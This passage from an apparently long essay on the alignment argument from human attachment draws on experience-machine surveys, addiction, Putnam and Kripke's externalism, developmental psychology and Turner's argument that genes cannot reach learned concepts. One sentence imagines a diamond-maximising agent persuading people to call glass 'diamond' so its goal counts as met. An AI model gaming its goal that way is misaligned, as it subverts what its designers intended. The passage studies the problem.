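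Turner and Pope's remark that some people value diamonds is therefore true but less helpful than it looks. How people can talk about a substance they can't define is a separate question from what they value. An expert gemmologist knows exactly what diamond is, but may care about only a few particular stones and feel nothing about the diamond grit on a saw blade.

### Drugs, electrodes and artificial companions

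The choices in all the experience machine surveys are imaginary. People face a real choice with drugs, and some choose differently from the majority in the surveys. Severe addiction is the closest thing to wireheading in ordinary human life. An addicted person may give up a job, a marriage and contact with her children to keep taking a substance that acts on the brain's reward system more directly than food or company does.

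Brain electrodes come closer still. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. At the worst stage she used the device all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back.

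Her case is good evidence that direct stimulation can overpower a person's other attachments, but not that she never had any. Someone who wanted only the stimulation would seem to have no reason to ask her family to take it away. Many people with addictions also try to stop, sometimes for their children's sake. They seem to value their children and to be losing control of what they do, rather than to have discovered that they only ever wanted pleasure.

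People who refuse to try heroin are judging it by the values they have before any dose. Repeated use changes the brain, so someone who has taken it many times may judge it differently. The initial refusal supports the claim that people value things other than reward. Addiction can be consistent with that claim, though it shows that a strong enough reward can weaken those values, or at least their hold on behaviour.

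Virtual worlds are a milder challenge. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online world where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But real people usually control the other characters, so friendships formed there are usually with real people. This fits Weijers's finding that people matter more than reality in general.

Some users become deeply attached to AI companions, which have no person behind them. Some may believe the program has feelings, in which case they want a real relationship and may be mistaken about having one. For others the conversation may be enough, as the sceptic would predict. Still others seem attached to the particular program. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed its chatbots in 2023, many users grieved and complained that theirs was no longer the same. But the update also changed the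 conversations, so their grief doesn't show whether they missed the individual or the experience.

An experiment can keep an experience the same and change only what people believe about its source. Rubin and colleagues, whose work is described in Zhao's (2025) *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, found that people rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human, rather than an AI system, had written them. A comforting message is evidently worth more to many people if somebody meant it, though a difference in ratings doesn't show how much they would give up to get a reply from a human.

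### How much of the premise survives

The premise was that some people value particular things outside their own minds, such as diamonds or their families. The part about families is well supported. People turn down pleasant copies of their relatives, and these refusals are so common that status quo bias probably doesn't explain all of them. Enough pleasure or a badly placed electrode can override the attachment in some people, but the premise doesn't depend on it being unbreakable.

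The part about diamonds is weaker. Some people surely love the substance itself, but the experiments and the jewellery market mostly show attachment to individual objects and to their origins or past owners. Turner and Pope could reasonably reply that attachment to one blanket is still attachment to something real, and needs explaining just as much. But the ontology identification problem was posed about a machine whose goal is to have more of a certain material, wherever it is and however it came about. Copying a child's attachment to her blanket might produce a machine that guards one particular diamond and doesn't try to make more.

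## How can someone care about diamonds without knowing what diamond is?

Most people who want a diamond ring couldn't tell a diamond from cubic zirconia, a cheap lookalike that contains no carbon. Many would still feel cheated if a jeweller sold them the lookalike. They seem to want a particular substance, although they know nothing that distinguishes it from the imitation.

It is puzzling that someone can care about diamonds without knowing what diamond is if, as many philosophers used to think, a word refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. A typical buyer might describe diamond as "a clear, hard, sparkling stone that people put in engagement rings", and cubic zirconia fits that description well. Around 1970 two American philosophers, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, independently argued that reference usually works differently.

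### Twin Earth and the elm tree

In a 1975 essay, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth might then have had a double on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argued that the Earth speaker's word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ, so the difference in reference must have come from something outside their minds.

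Hilary Putnam's explanation was that people learn words like "water" from samples. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover any liquid that is the same as the one in the glass, unless the glass turns out to hold something else, such as gin. Whether two liquids are the same depends on their important physical properties, which people may take centuries to discover.

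Putnam's other main example was his own inability to tell an elm from a beech. He said that his ideas of the two trees were identical. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, someone who wears a gold ring needs the word "gold" but can leave testing the metal to other people.

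Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, describes how names pass from person to person. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to others. A man who overhears the name "Richard Feynman" in a market can then refer to Feynman, even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. He may have forgotten where he heard the name, but the chain of speakers still leads back to Feynman.

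*Kripke's alternative picture of reference* (Speaks, 2018) separates how a name first gets its reference from how it keeps it. The name starts with a "baptism", in which somebody points at the thing or describes it. It keeps its reference only if each new speaker intends to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because she likes the sound does not intend this, so her use of the name does not refer to the emperor.

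Kripke thought that words for substances work much the same way. Gold is the substance that almost all the items in some original sample are made of. He said "almost all" because a few pieces might be fool's gold, a different mineral that looks similar.

Putnam's and Kripke's view became known as externalism because it holds that what people refer to depends partly on the world outside their heads. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerated only slightly when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." In *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, Jacquette (2016) reopens the question of what Putnam's story proves and distinguishes trying to refer to something from succeeding.

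### Buying a diamond

Suppose Ana wants a diamond. Long before she was born, people found some unusually hard, clear stones and gave them a name. Others translated the name and passed it on, and Ana learned the word "diamond" from her mother. She knows only that diamonds are clear, sparkling and expensive. But she intends to use the word as her mother did, so it refers to the substance those early stones were made of.

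Suppose a dishonest jeweller sells a customer cubic zirconia, and she is delighted with it. On Putnam and Kripke's account, she asked for a diamond and didn't get one, even if nobody ever finds out. If an expert later tells her the truth, she will probably say that the stone was never what she wanted, rather than that she used to want stones like it and has changed her mind.

Putnam stated his rule for all possible situations. Adapted to diamonds, it says that for any situation W and anything x in W,

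x is diamond ⇔ x is the same substance as the stones that *we actually* call "diamond".

He contrasted this with a rule in which the samples are whatever people *in W* call "diamond". Under that rule, an agent that wanted to maximise diamonds could persuade everyone to call glass "diamond", and the world would then count as full of diamonds. Under Putnam's rule this would gain the agent nothing, because the samples are still the original stones.

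The account also suggests how a desire could survive an ontological shift. In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant showed that diamond consists of carbon. People who wanted diamonds did not have to work out what to want instead. *Naming and Necessity* denies that such discoveries change a word's meaning. People had always used "diamond" for that kind of stuff, whatever it turned out to be. The programmers of 1900 tied their goal to one theory of what diamond is, so the goal failed when their machine stopped using that theory.

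However, a machine could use Putnam's rule only if it could find the samples in its new world model and judge what else was the "same substance". People seem to make such judgements easily, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

### Belief in a hidden nature

Ana treats sparkle as a sign of diamond, but one that could mislead her. Many psychologists would explain this by psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that members of a kind share a hidden property that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. People can assume that such a property exists, and that an expert might be able to identify it, without knowing what it is.

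The psychologist Susan Gelman and others have found signs of this tendency in young children. In 1986 Gelman and Ellen Markman showed four-year-olds a tropical fish and a dolphin, and told them that the fish breathes underwater while the dolphin comes up for air. They then showed the children a shark that looked more like the dolphin, and called it a fish. In problems like this one, the children relied on the shared name about two-thirds of the time. They apparently assumed that things with the same name are alike in ways they can't see.

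Frank Keil's 1989 experiments set appearance against origins more directly. He told children about doctors who shaved a raccoon, dyed its fur black, painted a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. He then showed them a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk. Most kindergarten children said it was now a skunk, while most nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. When the doctors in the story turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it had become a bird feeder.

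The youngest children may have thought that the operation changed the animal's insides as well. They resisted bigger changes, and denied that a porcupine could become a cactus. But they were easier to fool than the older children, so the tendency to look past appearances seems to grow with age and knowledge.

Essentialism would explain why Ana accepts the expert's correction. But people also attribute hidden essences to castes and nationalities, which have none. The habit helps people refer to diamonds because diamonds do share a hidden structure.

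### Following a thing before knowing what it is

A child can also become attached to one stone without thinking about substances. She only has to keep track of it, and infants can do that surprisingly early.

In 1995 Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds an object moving behind one of two screens. After a pause, an identical object came out from behind the other screen, though nothing had crossed the gap between them. When the screens were gone, these infants looked longer at a single object than at two, which suggests that one object surprised them. Infants who had seen an object cross the gap showed the opposite preference. The infants seemed to assume that an object can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between them.

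A year later Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested whether infants also count objects by their kind. A toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it, and then a ball did the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that there were two toys. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one, but ten-month-olds did not. Yet if the ten-month-olds had first seen both toys at once, one on each side, they too seemed to expect two. Infants could tell that there were two objects from their separate paths before they could tell from the difference between a duck and a ball.

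Other researchers have disputed this timetable. Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon found that younger infants could use differences in appearance when the task was simpler. Xu and Carey's result may therefore reflect the difficulty of their task as well as what infants understand. But both sides agree that infants can follow an object while knowing almost nothing about what it is.

This ability gives a child something like Kripke's baptism without words. She can fix her attention on *that one*, keep track of it, and learn more about it later. She may discover that her stone is quartz, or even worn glass, but it will still be her stone.

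Following a path helps much less with a substance, which has no single path. In an experiment by Gavin Huntley-Fenner and colleagues, eight-month-olds lost track of piles of sand behind screens but kept track of solid objects that looked like piles of sand. Rips and Hespos (2015) suggest that people think of objects as things that physical forces have shaped from matter, which would help explain how they treat an object and its substance differently. For example, if Ana drops her diamond ring into a volcano and buys another, she has a diamond again, but not the one she lost.

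### Which kind does a sample pick out?

Every sample belongs to many kinds. The stone Ana's mother pointed to may also have been a gem, a crystal, a piece of carbon and an expensive present. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because someone has to settle whether the stone is a sample as a gem, as carbon or as something else.

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* discusses an early version of this question, raised by the philosopher Peter Geach, who argued that any act of pointing is ambiguous. Someone who points at Richard Nixon might be naming his nose, so to name Nixon she must have in mind that she is naming a *man*. Kripke replied that even if such a thought guides the pointing, it could be false. The biblical Lot, for example, could have named his visitors while believing they were men, though they were angels.

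More examples can narrow the choice. The table shows which materials would count as diamond under five readings of the word.

| "Diamond" means | Cubic zirconia | Graphite | Diamond grit | Lonsdaleite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clear, sparkling stone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Carbon in any form | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gem-quality diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
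| Carbon in diamond's usual crystal pattern | No | No | Yes | No |

A teacher can eliminate the first reading by saying that cubic zirconia isn't diamond, the second by excluding graphite (the soft carbon in pencils), and the third by including the grit on a saw blade. The last two readings classify all three materials the same way. They differ only on lonsdaleite, a form of carbon with the same four bonds per atom but a different crystal pattern. Scientists first identified it in a meteorite in 1967, so no teacher could have used it as an example before then. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond mentions only the four bonds, so it includes lonsdaleite.

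Samples can also support a broad reading. *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023) points out that people often count heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as a kind of water, and that ordinary pure water usually contains a little heavy hydrogen. Similarly, about 1% of the carbon in most diamonds is the heavier carbon-13. This gives some reason to count carbon-14 versions as diamonds too, since the original samples contained more than one type of carbon atom.

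People seem to favor some of the possible readings from the start. In 1991 Nancy Soja, Carey and Spelke taught two-year-olds invented words. When a word named a solid object, the children applied it to other objects of the same shape, even ones made of something else. When it named a substance such as hair gel, they applied it to more of the same substance. These habits make many words easier to learn, but a child who treated a diamond like any other solid object would first guess that "diamond" meant things of that shape.

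Putnam knew that a sample could also contain more than one substance. His example was jade, a word that covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He thought that if Earth's lakes had contained plenty of both H2O and XYZ, there would have been two kinds of water.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued that jade's history is a harder case for Putnam's account. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. They could tell the new stone was different, but they eventually called it jade anyway. LaPorte concludes that the earlier use of the word hadn't settled whether it applied to jadeite. If he is right, no amount of research into old samples would have allowed a machine in 1700 to determine whether to collect jadeite.

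### Do people really use words this way?

Putnam and Kripke mostly relied on their own judgements about imaginary cases. When psychologists began to test other people, the results were less tidy.

For *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) asked students how much H2O they thought various liquids contained. They thought tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, so a minimum H2O content can't explain why people call salt water "water" but not tea. The paper's four experiments, with 159 undergraduates in total, suggested that a liquid's source, location and use also affect what people call it.

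Putnam has a partial answer. People who refuse to call tea "water" would still agree that it is mostly water. They say "tea" because the more specific name is more useful, just as a builder who wants a bit tipped with diamond grit asks for a drill bit, not for diamond. So what people call a thing is imperfect evidence of what they think it is made of.

*Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2017) tested the Twin Earth story and similar stories about gold and tigers, each about something with a different hidden structure from the familiar kind. Of 600 people recruited online, 391 passed two comprehension checks. Some of these 391 had read that the thing also looked different, and most of them said it did not belong to the kind. The rest had read that it looked and behaved just like the familiar kind, and they answered as follows.

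| Answer about the lookalike | Gold | Tiger | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one sense it is, but in another it isn't truly | 68% | 42% | 54% |
| It is not | 26% | 37% | 25% |
| It is | 6% | 21% | 21% |

The most popular answer in every case was that the word has two senses. Putnam's answer, that the lookalike isn't water, came a distant second for water and gold. Some people may have chosen the two-senses answer because it sounded thoughtful, but in a second experiment, 92 people who read about the lookalikes rated its two halves separately and on average agreed mildly with both.

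People's judgments also depended on context. They were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid "water" when a town restricted home-made pools than when a university had to supply water for a chemistry test. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, among online participants and 193 graduate students at leading American universities, so lack of education probably doesn't explain it.

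Gold is the closest of these examples to diamond, and only 6% of people said without qualification that the fake was gold. This suggests that hidden structure matters a great deal to most people. But if "diamond" also has two senses, an instruction to make diamonds is ambiguous, and a machine that filled the world with perfect lookalikes would have followed the instruction in one of those senses.

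Kripke imagined that the logician Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous proof about arithmetic from an unknown man called Schmidt. Most people who have heard of Gödel could say only that he discovered the proof. If names worked by description, these people would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel", which seemed to Kripke plainly wrong.

In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave versions of this story to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. About 57% of the Western students' answers agreed with Kripke, compared with about 32% of the Chinese students'. The groups did not differ significantly on another of Kripke's cases, about the biblical prophet Jonah.

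The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that the students had answered a question *about* reference, which tests their theories of language and not how they use names. Machery and two colleagues then asked people whether a speaker's statement about Gödel was true, and got similar results. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found that the original question could be read from either the speaker's point of view or the narrator's, and that American students agreed with Kripke more often when the wording specified the narrator's. Barry Lam tested Cantonese speakers in Cantonese, with different stories, and found that they mostly agreed with Kripke. Machery's group replied that their original story, translated into Chinese, still produced the original result.

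Nearly half the Western answers also disagreed with Kripke, so people evidently vary within cultures too. But the dispute matters less for diamonds and mothers, because the story is about a stranger whom the speaker knows only by one supposed achievement. A child who has met her mother doesn't depend on such a description, and no one has shown that people in Hong Kong would accept a lookalike mother.

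### Referring to something and wanting it

Putnam and Kripke explained reference, but the argument from human attachment needs an explanation of desire. Putnam could refer to molybdenum while knowing little more than that it is a metal, and he could do so without wanting any. Similarly, a machine might refer to diamonds but use the concept only to make predictions. Even if a language model's words refer to things in the world, which is a separate dispute, that wouldn't show what the model is trying to bring about.

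A person may also want something other than what her words refer to. Ana might ask for a diamond, learn that her stone is cubic zirconia, and not mind. Her word "diamond" would have referred to carbon crystals all along, but she would have wanted sparkle. Her reaction to the news would be better evidence of what she wanted than her request.

The division of linguistic labour only works if somebody can do the experts' part. Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognise them because other people can. The first people to find diamonds had no experts to consult, and a machine that discovered a new physics before any human did would have none either. In those cases, speakers have to rely on samples and on their own judgement of what counts as the same kind of thing.

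Expert opinion can also become a proxy for diamonds. Ana wants a real diamond, and she trusts a certificate because certified stones are usually diamonds. If she wanted whatever experts certified, she could bribe an expert to certify a fake and be satisfied. A machine that deferred to experts would need to treat their opinions as evidence about diamonds, as Ana does, and not as its goal.

### Does every odd case have a true answer?

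Even an honest expert might sometimes have no answer. Alignment researchers argued about this on an online forum, using the example of a machine that guards a diamond in a vault and has to report whether the diamond is still there.

One group of researchers imagined a method that could learn the concept from easy examples. It would never say yes when the true answer was no, and it would always correctly say yes in at least one case outside the examples. They pointed out that its new answers could be added to the examples and the method run again, as many times as needed. Eventually it would seem to answer even the strangest questions about the diamond, including ones that depend on what people value. The researchers found that hard to believe, since the original examples contained only plain facts.

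A critic replied that the argument presupposes its conclusion by assuming that every case has a true answer. If someone takes the diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether it is still "the diamond". But the machine doesn't need such a fact, because it could answer "ambiguous" and choose plans under which the diamond clearly stays in the vault.

The difficulty is recognising which cases are ambiguous. One researcher imagined a surgical machine that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy but soon starves, because its reversed body can't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be fine. He concluded that a machine needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to identify which changes are unacceptable.

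Putnam's rule can explain part of the contrast without mentioning values. Diamond's crystal pattern is the same as its mirror image, so the reversed stone is still the same substance, whereas reversing the dog turns many of its molecules into different substances. But the rule doesn't explain why the new molecules matter to the dog's owner when a new set of carbon atoms in the dog's body would not. It also doesn't determine whether the rebuilt stone is the same diamond, since it contains the same stuff as the original. That depends on whether the owner of the vault wants any diamond or the one his grandmother wore, and if he wants hers, he may never have considered whether it could survive being taken apart.

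## Can genes attach a desire to a concept the brain has yet to learn?

Knowing how a child refers to her mother or to a diamond doesn't explain why she wants either. Perhaps her genes built a circuit that detects when she is thinking about her family and makes the thought pleasant. Turner and Pope's third premise, that genes don't contain finished desires, would then be false, at least for desires about family, and an engineer could learn much less from her upbringing.

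Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022) that genes almost certainly can't build such a circuit. The circuit would have to connect to the brain cells that represent her family. But she has no concept of her family until she learns one, and her genes don't specify where in her brain that concept will form.

### The tree in the untrained network

Turner compares this with the problem facing an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn its own world model, and she can assume that its concept of a tree will be much like hers. She wants its utility function to look up how many trees the AI believes there are. But she has to write this function before training, when the network's connections are still random numbers.

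Suppose that after one training run, unit 412 of the network is active whenever the AI thinks about trees. After another run from a different random start, unit 412 might respond to red cars, while thirty other units together represent trees. A rule that rewards activity in unit 412 would make the first AI want trees and the second want red cars. This is information inaccessibility, the difficulty of finding a learned concept in a brain or network whose learned layout could not be known beforehand.

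Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty. Most of a person's world model is probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and he thinks the cortex probably starts with random connections. If so, genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status.

Turner's list of things that genes can't detect also includes ontological shifts. Someone who learns that animals are made of cells usually still loves her dog. On his view, she has no inborn program that detects the shift and repairs her values. Whatever kept people wanting diamonds after Tennant's discovery must therefore be a more general feature of how people learn.

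The cells that carry signals from the retina, however, are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to them and have it trigger a reward. Turner also accepts that genes shape the whole adult brain indirectly, as an engineer's training code shapes a network. He denies only that genes can build a circuit that is active exactly when a person thinks about a concept such as death.

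In an appendix, he says that at least one of three things must be true:

- Genes overcame information inaccessibility, and AI designers could overcome it too.
- Genes overcame it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach the vast majority of interesting human concepts.

Turner argues for the last of these.

### People blind from birth

However, different people's brains have similar layouts. In sighted people, the cells that detect edges are in roughly the same place at the back of the head. Perhaps shape detectors form at a predictable distance from them, and the concept of a person at a predictable distance from both. Genes could then build a circuit that connects to the place where that concept will form.

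Turner answers that people blind from birth have differently arranged brains. For example, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that parts of the "visual" cortex in people born blind respond to spoken language. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people's brains store the concept of a person would probably miss that concept in a blind person's brain. If such a circuit were an important cause of caring about others, blind people should care less, but they plainly don't.

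This is a good argument against a fixed address that depends on vision, but blind and sighted brains differ less than Turner suggests. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned the brains of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. A region on the underside of the brain responded more to the faces than to the other objects, and it was in about the same place as the region that responds to seen faces in sighted people. So at least one region involved in recognising people seems to form in roughly its usual place without sight.

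Genes could also use several cues at once. A blind baby still hears her mother's voice, smells her and feels her touch. If any one of these were enough, losing the visual cue would do little harm, so the evidence from blindness doesn't rule out a mechanism with several cues.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Genes probably don't specify the cortex in detail, because the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which could store about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A short program can generate an enormous pattern, so this doesn't prove that experience supplies all the remaining detail, but a child does have to learn its own mother's face from experience.

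Experience also seems necessary for some basic abilities. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three monkeys that never saw a face because the people who raised them always wore masks. These monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that respond to faces in other monkeys.

The cortex has structure before it learns from experience, because its large-scale connections are mostly in place early. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The children's connections at five predicted where the region that responds to written words would be at eight, even though genes can hardly have evolved to build a reading region, since writing is only about 5,000 years old.

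The premise that the cortex learns from scratch is therefore roughly right about what individual cells come to represent, but too strong about where broad kinds of information end up. Turner says his argument could hold without this premise, because concepts might be inaccessible to the genome even in a cortex with a lot of inborn structure.

But a predictable region may not be enough. A detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, showed about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. A connection that reached the right cubic millimetre would still have to reach the right cells within it, and which cells those are depends on a person's experience. In 2005, for instance, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a cell in one patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly any of the other photographs they showed.

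Rough placement has nevertheless made Turner less confident. He first put the chance that genes reach several interesting concepts at less than 4%. He raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of an old dispute about instinct. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected to calling a chick's pecking innate, since earlier research had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate does nothing to help us understand how it develops.

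In October 2024, Turner raised his estimate of the chance that genes reach these concepts to 30%, a big change given that he had described his conclusion that they don't as strongly held. He did so because of gradient routing, a training method he had helped develop. An engineer sorts the training examples into groups and lets each group change only a chosen part of the network, so what the network learns from those examples tends to end up in that part. Turner said it wasn't clear that genes do anything similar in the cortex, but that it seemed possible.

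### Choosing a concept by its examples

A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argued that genes could pick out a concept by examples or constraints it must fit, without needing its definition or its location in the brain. This is called extensional specification. In his deliberately silly illustration, the genes store ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has learned about the world, some mechanism shows it the pictures and connects a reward to whichever neuron responds most strongly.

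In symbols, if a(u, x) is the activity of neuron u when the brain receives cue x, the mechanism chooses the neuron with the largest value of

a(u, x₁) + a(u, x₂) + … + a(u, x₁₀).

Nothing in this rule depends on where the neuron is, so it would work equally well in two brains with completely different layouts.

When ten pictures are used to select one neuron from the roughly 16 billion in the cortex, accidental matches are not much of a problem. Suppose that a neuron with no connection to trees has a one in a hundred chance of responding to any given picture, independently of the others. The expected number of such neurons that respond to five pictures in a row is 16 billion × 0.01⁵, or 1.6. For all ten pictures, it is less than one billionth.

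Related concepts are a much bigger problem. The qua problem arises again here, because neurons for leaves, greenery or the outdoors would respond to most pictures of trees. The genes would also need to store contrasting examples, such as a lawn or a bare tree in winter. Even good examples might select the concept "looks like a tree" instead of "is a tree". *Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a similar difficulty with language models. Learning how people judge whether something is a tree helps a model predict their writing, but training on that writing does not reward it for learning whether their judgements are true.

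The commenter thought the method could also work for abstract concepts. Death, for instance, is what often follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A defender of Turner's view replied that ideas of death vary too much between cultures for this to work, and that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad. He added that people could come to fear death because it would frustrate their other desires. For example, he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, though his genes presumably never prepared him for that.

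The commenter answered that cultures agree on the parts that matter. Someone can believe in ghosts and still know that a dead lion won't bite. He conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears, though he thought some of those were abstract enough to need their own explanation. The balloon animal shows that a person can acquire a new aversion just by foreseeing consequences. But foresight can't be the source of all her desires, because she needs some desires before she can judge the consequences.

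Turner did not rule out extensional specification, but he compared it to the many alignment proposals that sound plausible and fail when somebody tries them. The comparison is partly fair, because nobody in the discussion identified a brain mechanism that stores the cues and runs the search. However, he was judging a family of possible mechanisms by one version that its inventor had called dumb.

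Simpler versions don't require genes to encode pictures. Another commenter suggested that an inborn face detector could store the face a baby sees most often and connect it to reward. Alternatively, the brain could store the faces of people whose smell resembles amniotic fluid, the liquid around a baby in the womb. The stored face would sometimes belong to an adoptive parent, which would fit the fact that adopted children usually love the people who raise them. A third commenter thought that crude inborn detectors guide the learning of many attachments, as when a newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees.

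Turner agreed that genes could store a face, but he doubted that this would locate the concept of family in a person's world model. A face circuit connected to the eyes responds when a child's mother comes into the room, but the child also misses her mother when she is out of sight. Some further process would have to extend the reward from the sight of the mother to the thought of her.

### Signals from the body

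A later reviewer called Turner's post influential but confused, because it treats the cortex as something genes must connect to desires after it has learned about the world. Animals fed themselves and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex, using circuits that regulated hunger, fear and much else through the state of the body. According to the reviewer, newer brain areas learn partly by predicting signals from these older circuits, so their concepts are tied to the old goals as they form.

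For example, suppose a man with a knife frightens a child, and her heart races. Her cortex learns to predict the racing heart along with the knife. Later, just thinking of such a man sets off some of the same reaction, even though no circuit had to locate the concept of an armed man in her brain.

Neuroscientists have found much of the mechanism this would require. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and sending these predictions across the cortex. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, review the signals that travel in both directions between the cortex and the body. Some help the brain recognise internal states such as hunger, and others help regulate them. Shaffer (2023) hypothesises that a mind develops out of the brain's predictive control of the body.

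Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but he asked how anyone knew that those circuits gave genes access to abstract concepts. His question is reasonable, since two-way wiring could exist without providing that access. The proposal is also more convincing for food than for families, because hunger has an obvious bodily signal, while it is less clear which signal would distinguish one's sister from a pleasant stranger.

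The reviewer's account is closer to Turner's than his tone suggests. In it, genes supply a racing heart, and learning connects it to knives. A commenter who made much the same proposal in 2022 admitted it was unclear whether to call this direct or indirect. The question hardly arises for diamonds, because genes could perhaps supply at most a liking for things that glitter.

### If values are heritable, are they hard-coded?

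The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection to the argument in *The heritability of human values* (October 2022). Twin studies show that genes account for a good part of the differences between people's values, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implied the opposite, because he read it as saying that genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience accounts for nearly everything afterwards.

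Heritability is a ratio,

H² = V(G) / V(P),

where V(P) is how much a trait varies among people and V(G) is how much of that variation comes from genetic differences. It measures what makes people differ, which can be quite unlike what makes them develop a trait at all. Genes build our arms, for example, but the heritability of the number of arms is close to zero, since most people with fewer than two have lost one in an accident.

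Turner replied to this kind of evidence with the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our distant ancestors did no algebra. Natural selection is therefore very unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn. Similarly, genes that made someone more sensitive to other people's smiles could influence how much she values friendship without containing any concept of a friend. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and he saw no conflict between this and shard theory.

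The rise with age also has a plausible explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain influenced shard theory, imagined a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing to her. If she never hears such ideas as a child, she won't hold them. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has probably found the ideas that suit her. Her genes influence her opinions more at forty than at ten because she has had more chances to learn.

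Miller also objected that if genes can't reach a finished concept because they can't scan the brain for it, they shouldn't be able to build a spine or a heart, which they can't scan for either. But genes influence a heart's growth from the start, and its cells respond to chemical signals that are much the same in every embryo, whereas the concept of one's own family depends on who is in the house.

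A commenter suggested a better test: looking for a gene that changes only how people think about seeking power. Finding one would show that genes can affect single concepts, even if only indirectly. Such a gene seems unlikely so far, because geneticists usually find that thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on a behavioural trait, and many of these variants also affect other traits.

### What each outcome would mean

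The argument from human attachment would be much stronger if genes do pick out learned concepts by example and engineers could copy the method. It would then support the claim that a designer can choose a target in advance, because evolution would in effect have done so with food, danger or kin. An engineer could store a few examples of diamond, wait until the AI had learned about the world, and attach its goal to the concept that best fitted them. But the commenter who proposed extensional specification did not expect it to keep working in far more capable minds.

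Genes might instead rely on something engineers can't reproduce. Evolution tested brain designs on countless animals and kept those that led to more offspring. Nobody could safely do the same with powerful AI systems. In that case, humans would still be proof that minds can care about external things, but Turner and Pope's fourth premise, that human learning is a useful guide to training AI, would fail where engineers most need it.

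Finally, suppose Turner is right that genes almost never act directly on learned concepts. People then come to love their families through crude rewards and ordinary learning, and their genes never have to locate the concept "family" in the brain. This would support the claim that crude reward can produce minds that care about external things, and it would give engineers some hope of avoiding the search for the diamond concept. But engineers would have less control over the result. Nearly everyone comes to care about some other people, but with the same inborn rewards, one person becomes devoted to diamonds and another to old trains.

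The evidence so far best fits a mixture in which genes roughly determine where some kinds of information go and supply a few crude cues, and the brain learns the rest. This mixture might attach a child to her mother quite reliably, but it would help an engineer whose target is diamond much less, because she would have to invent the cues herself.

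## How does a brain come to care about one particular person or thing?

A chick follows its mother within a day or so of hatching. Its genes can't contain a description of that particular hen, so it has to learn which hen is its mother. Biologists call this kind of learning imprinting, and they understand it better than almost any other form of attachment.

### Chicks that follow a box

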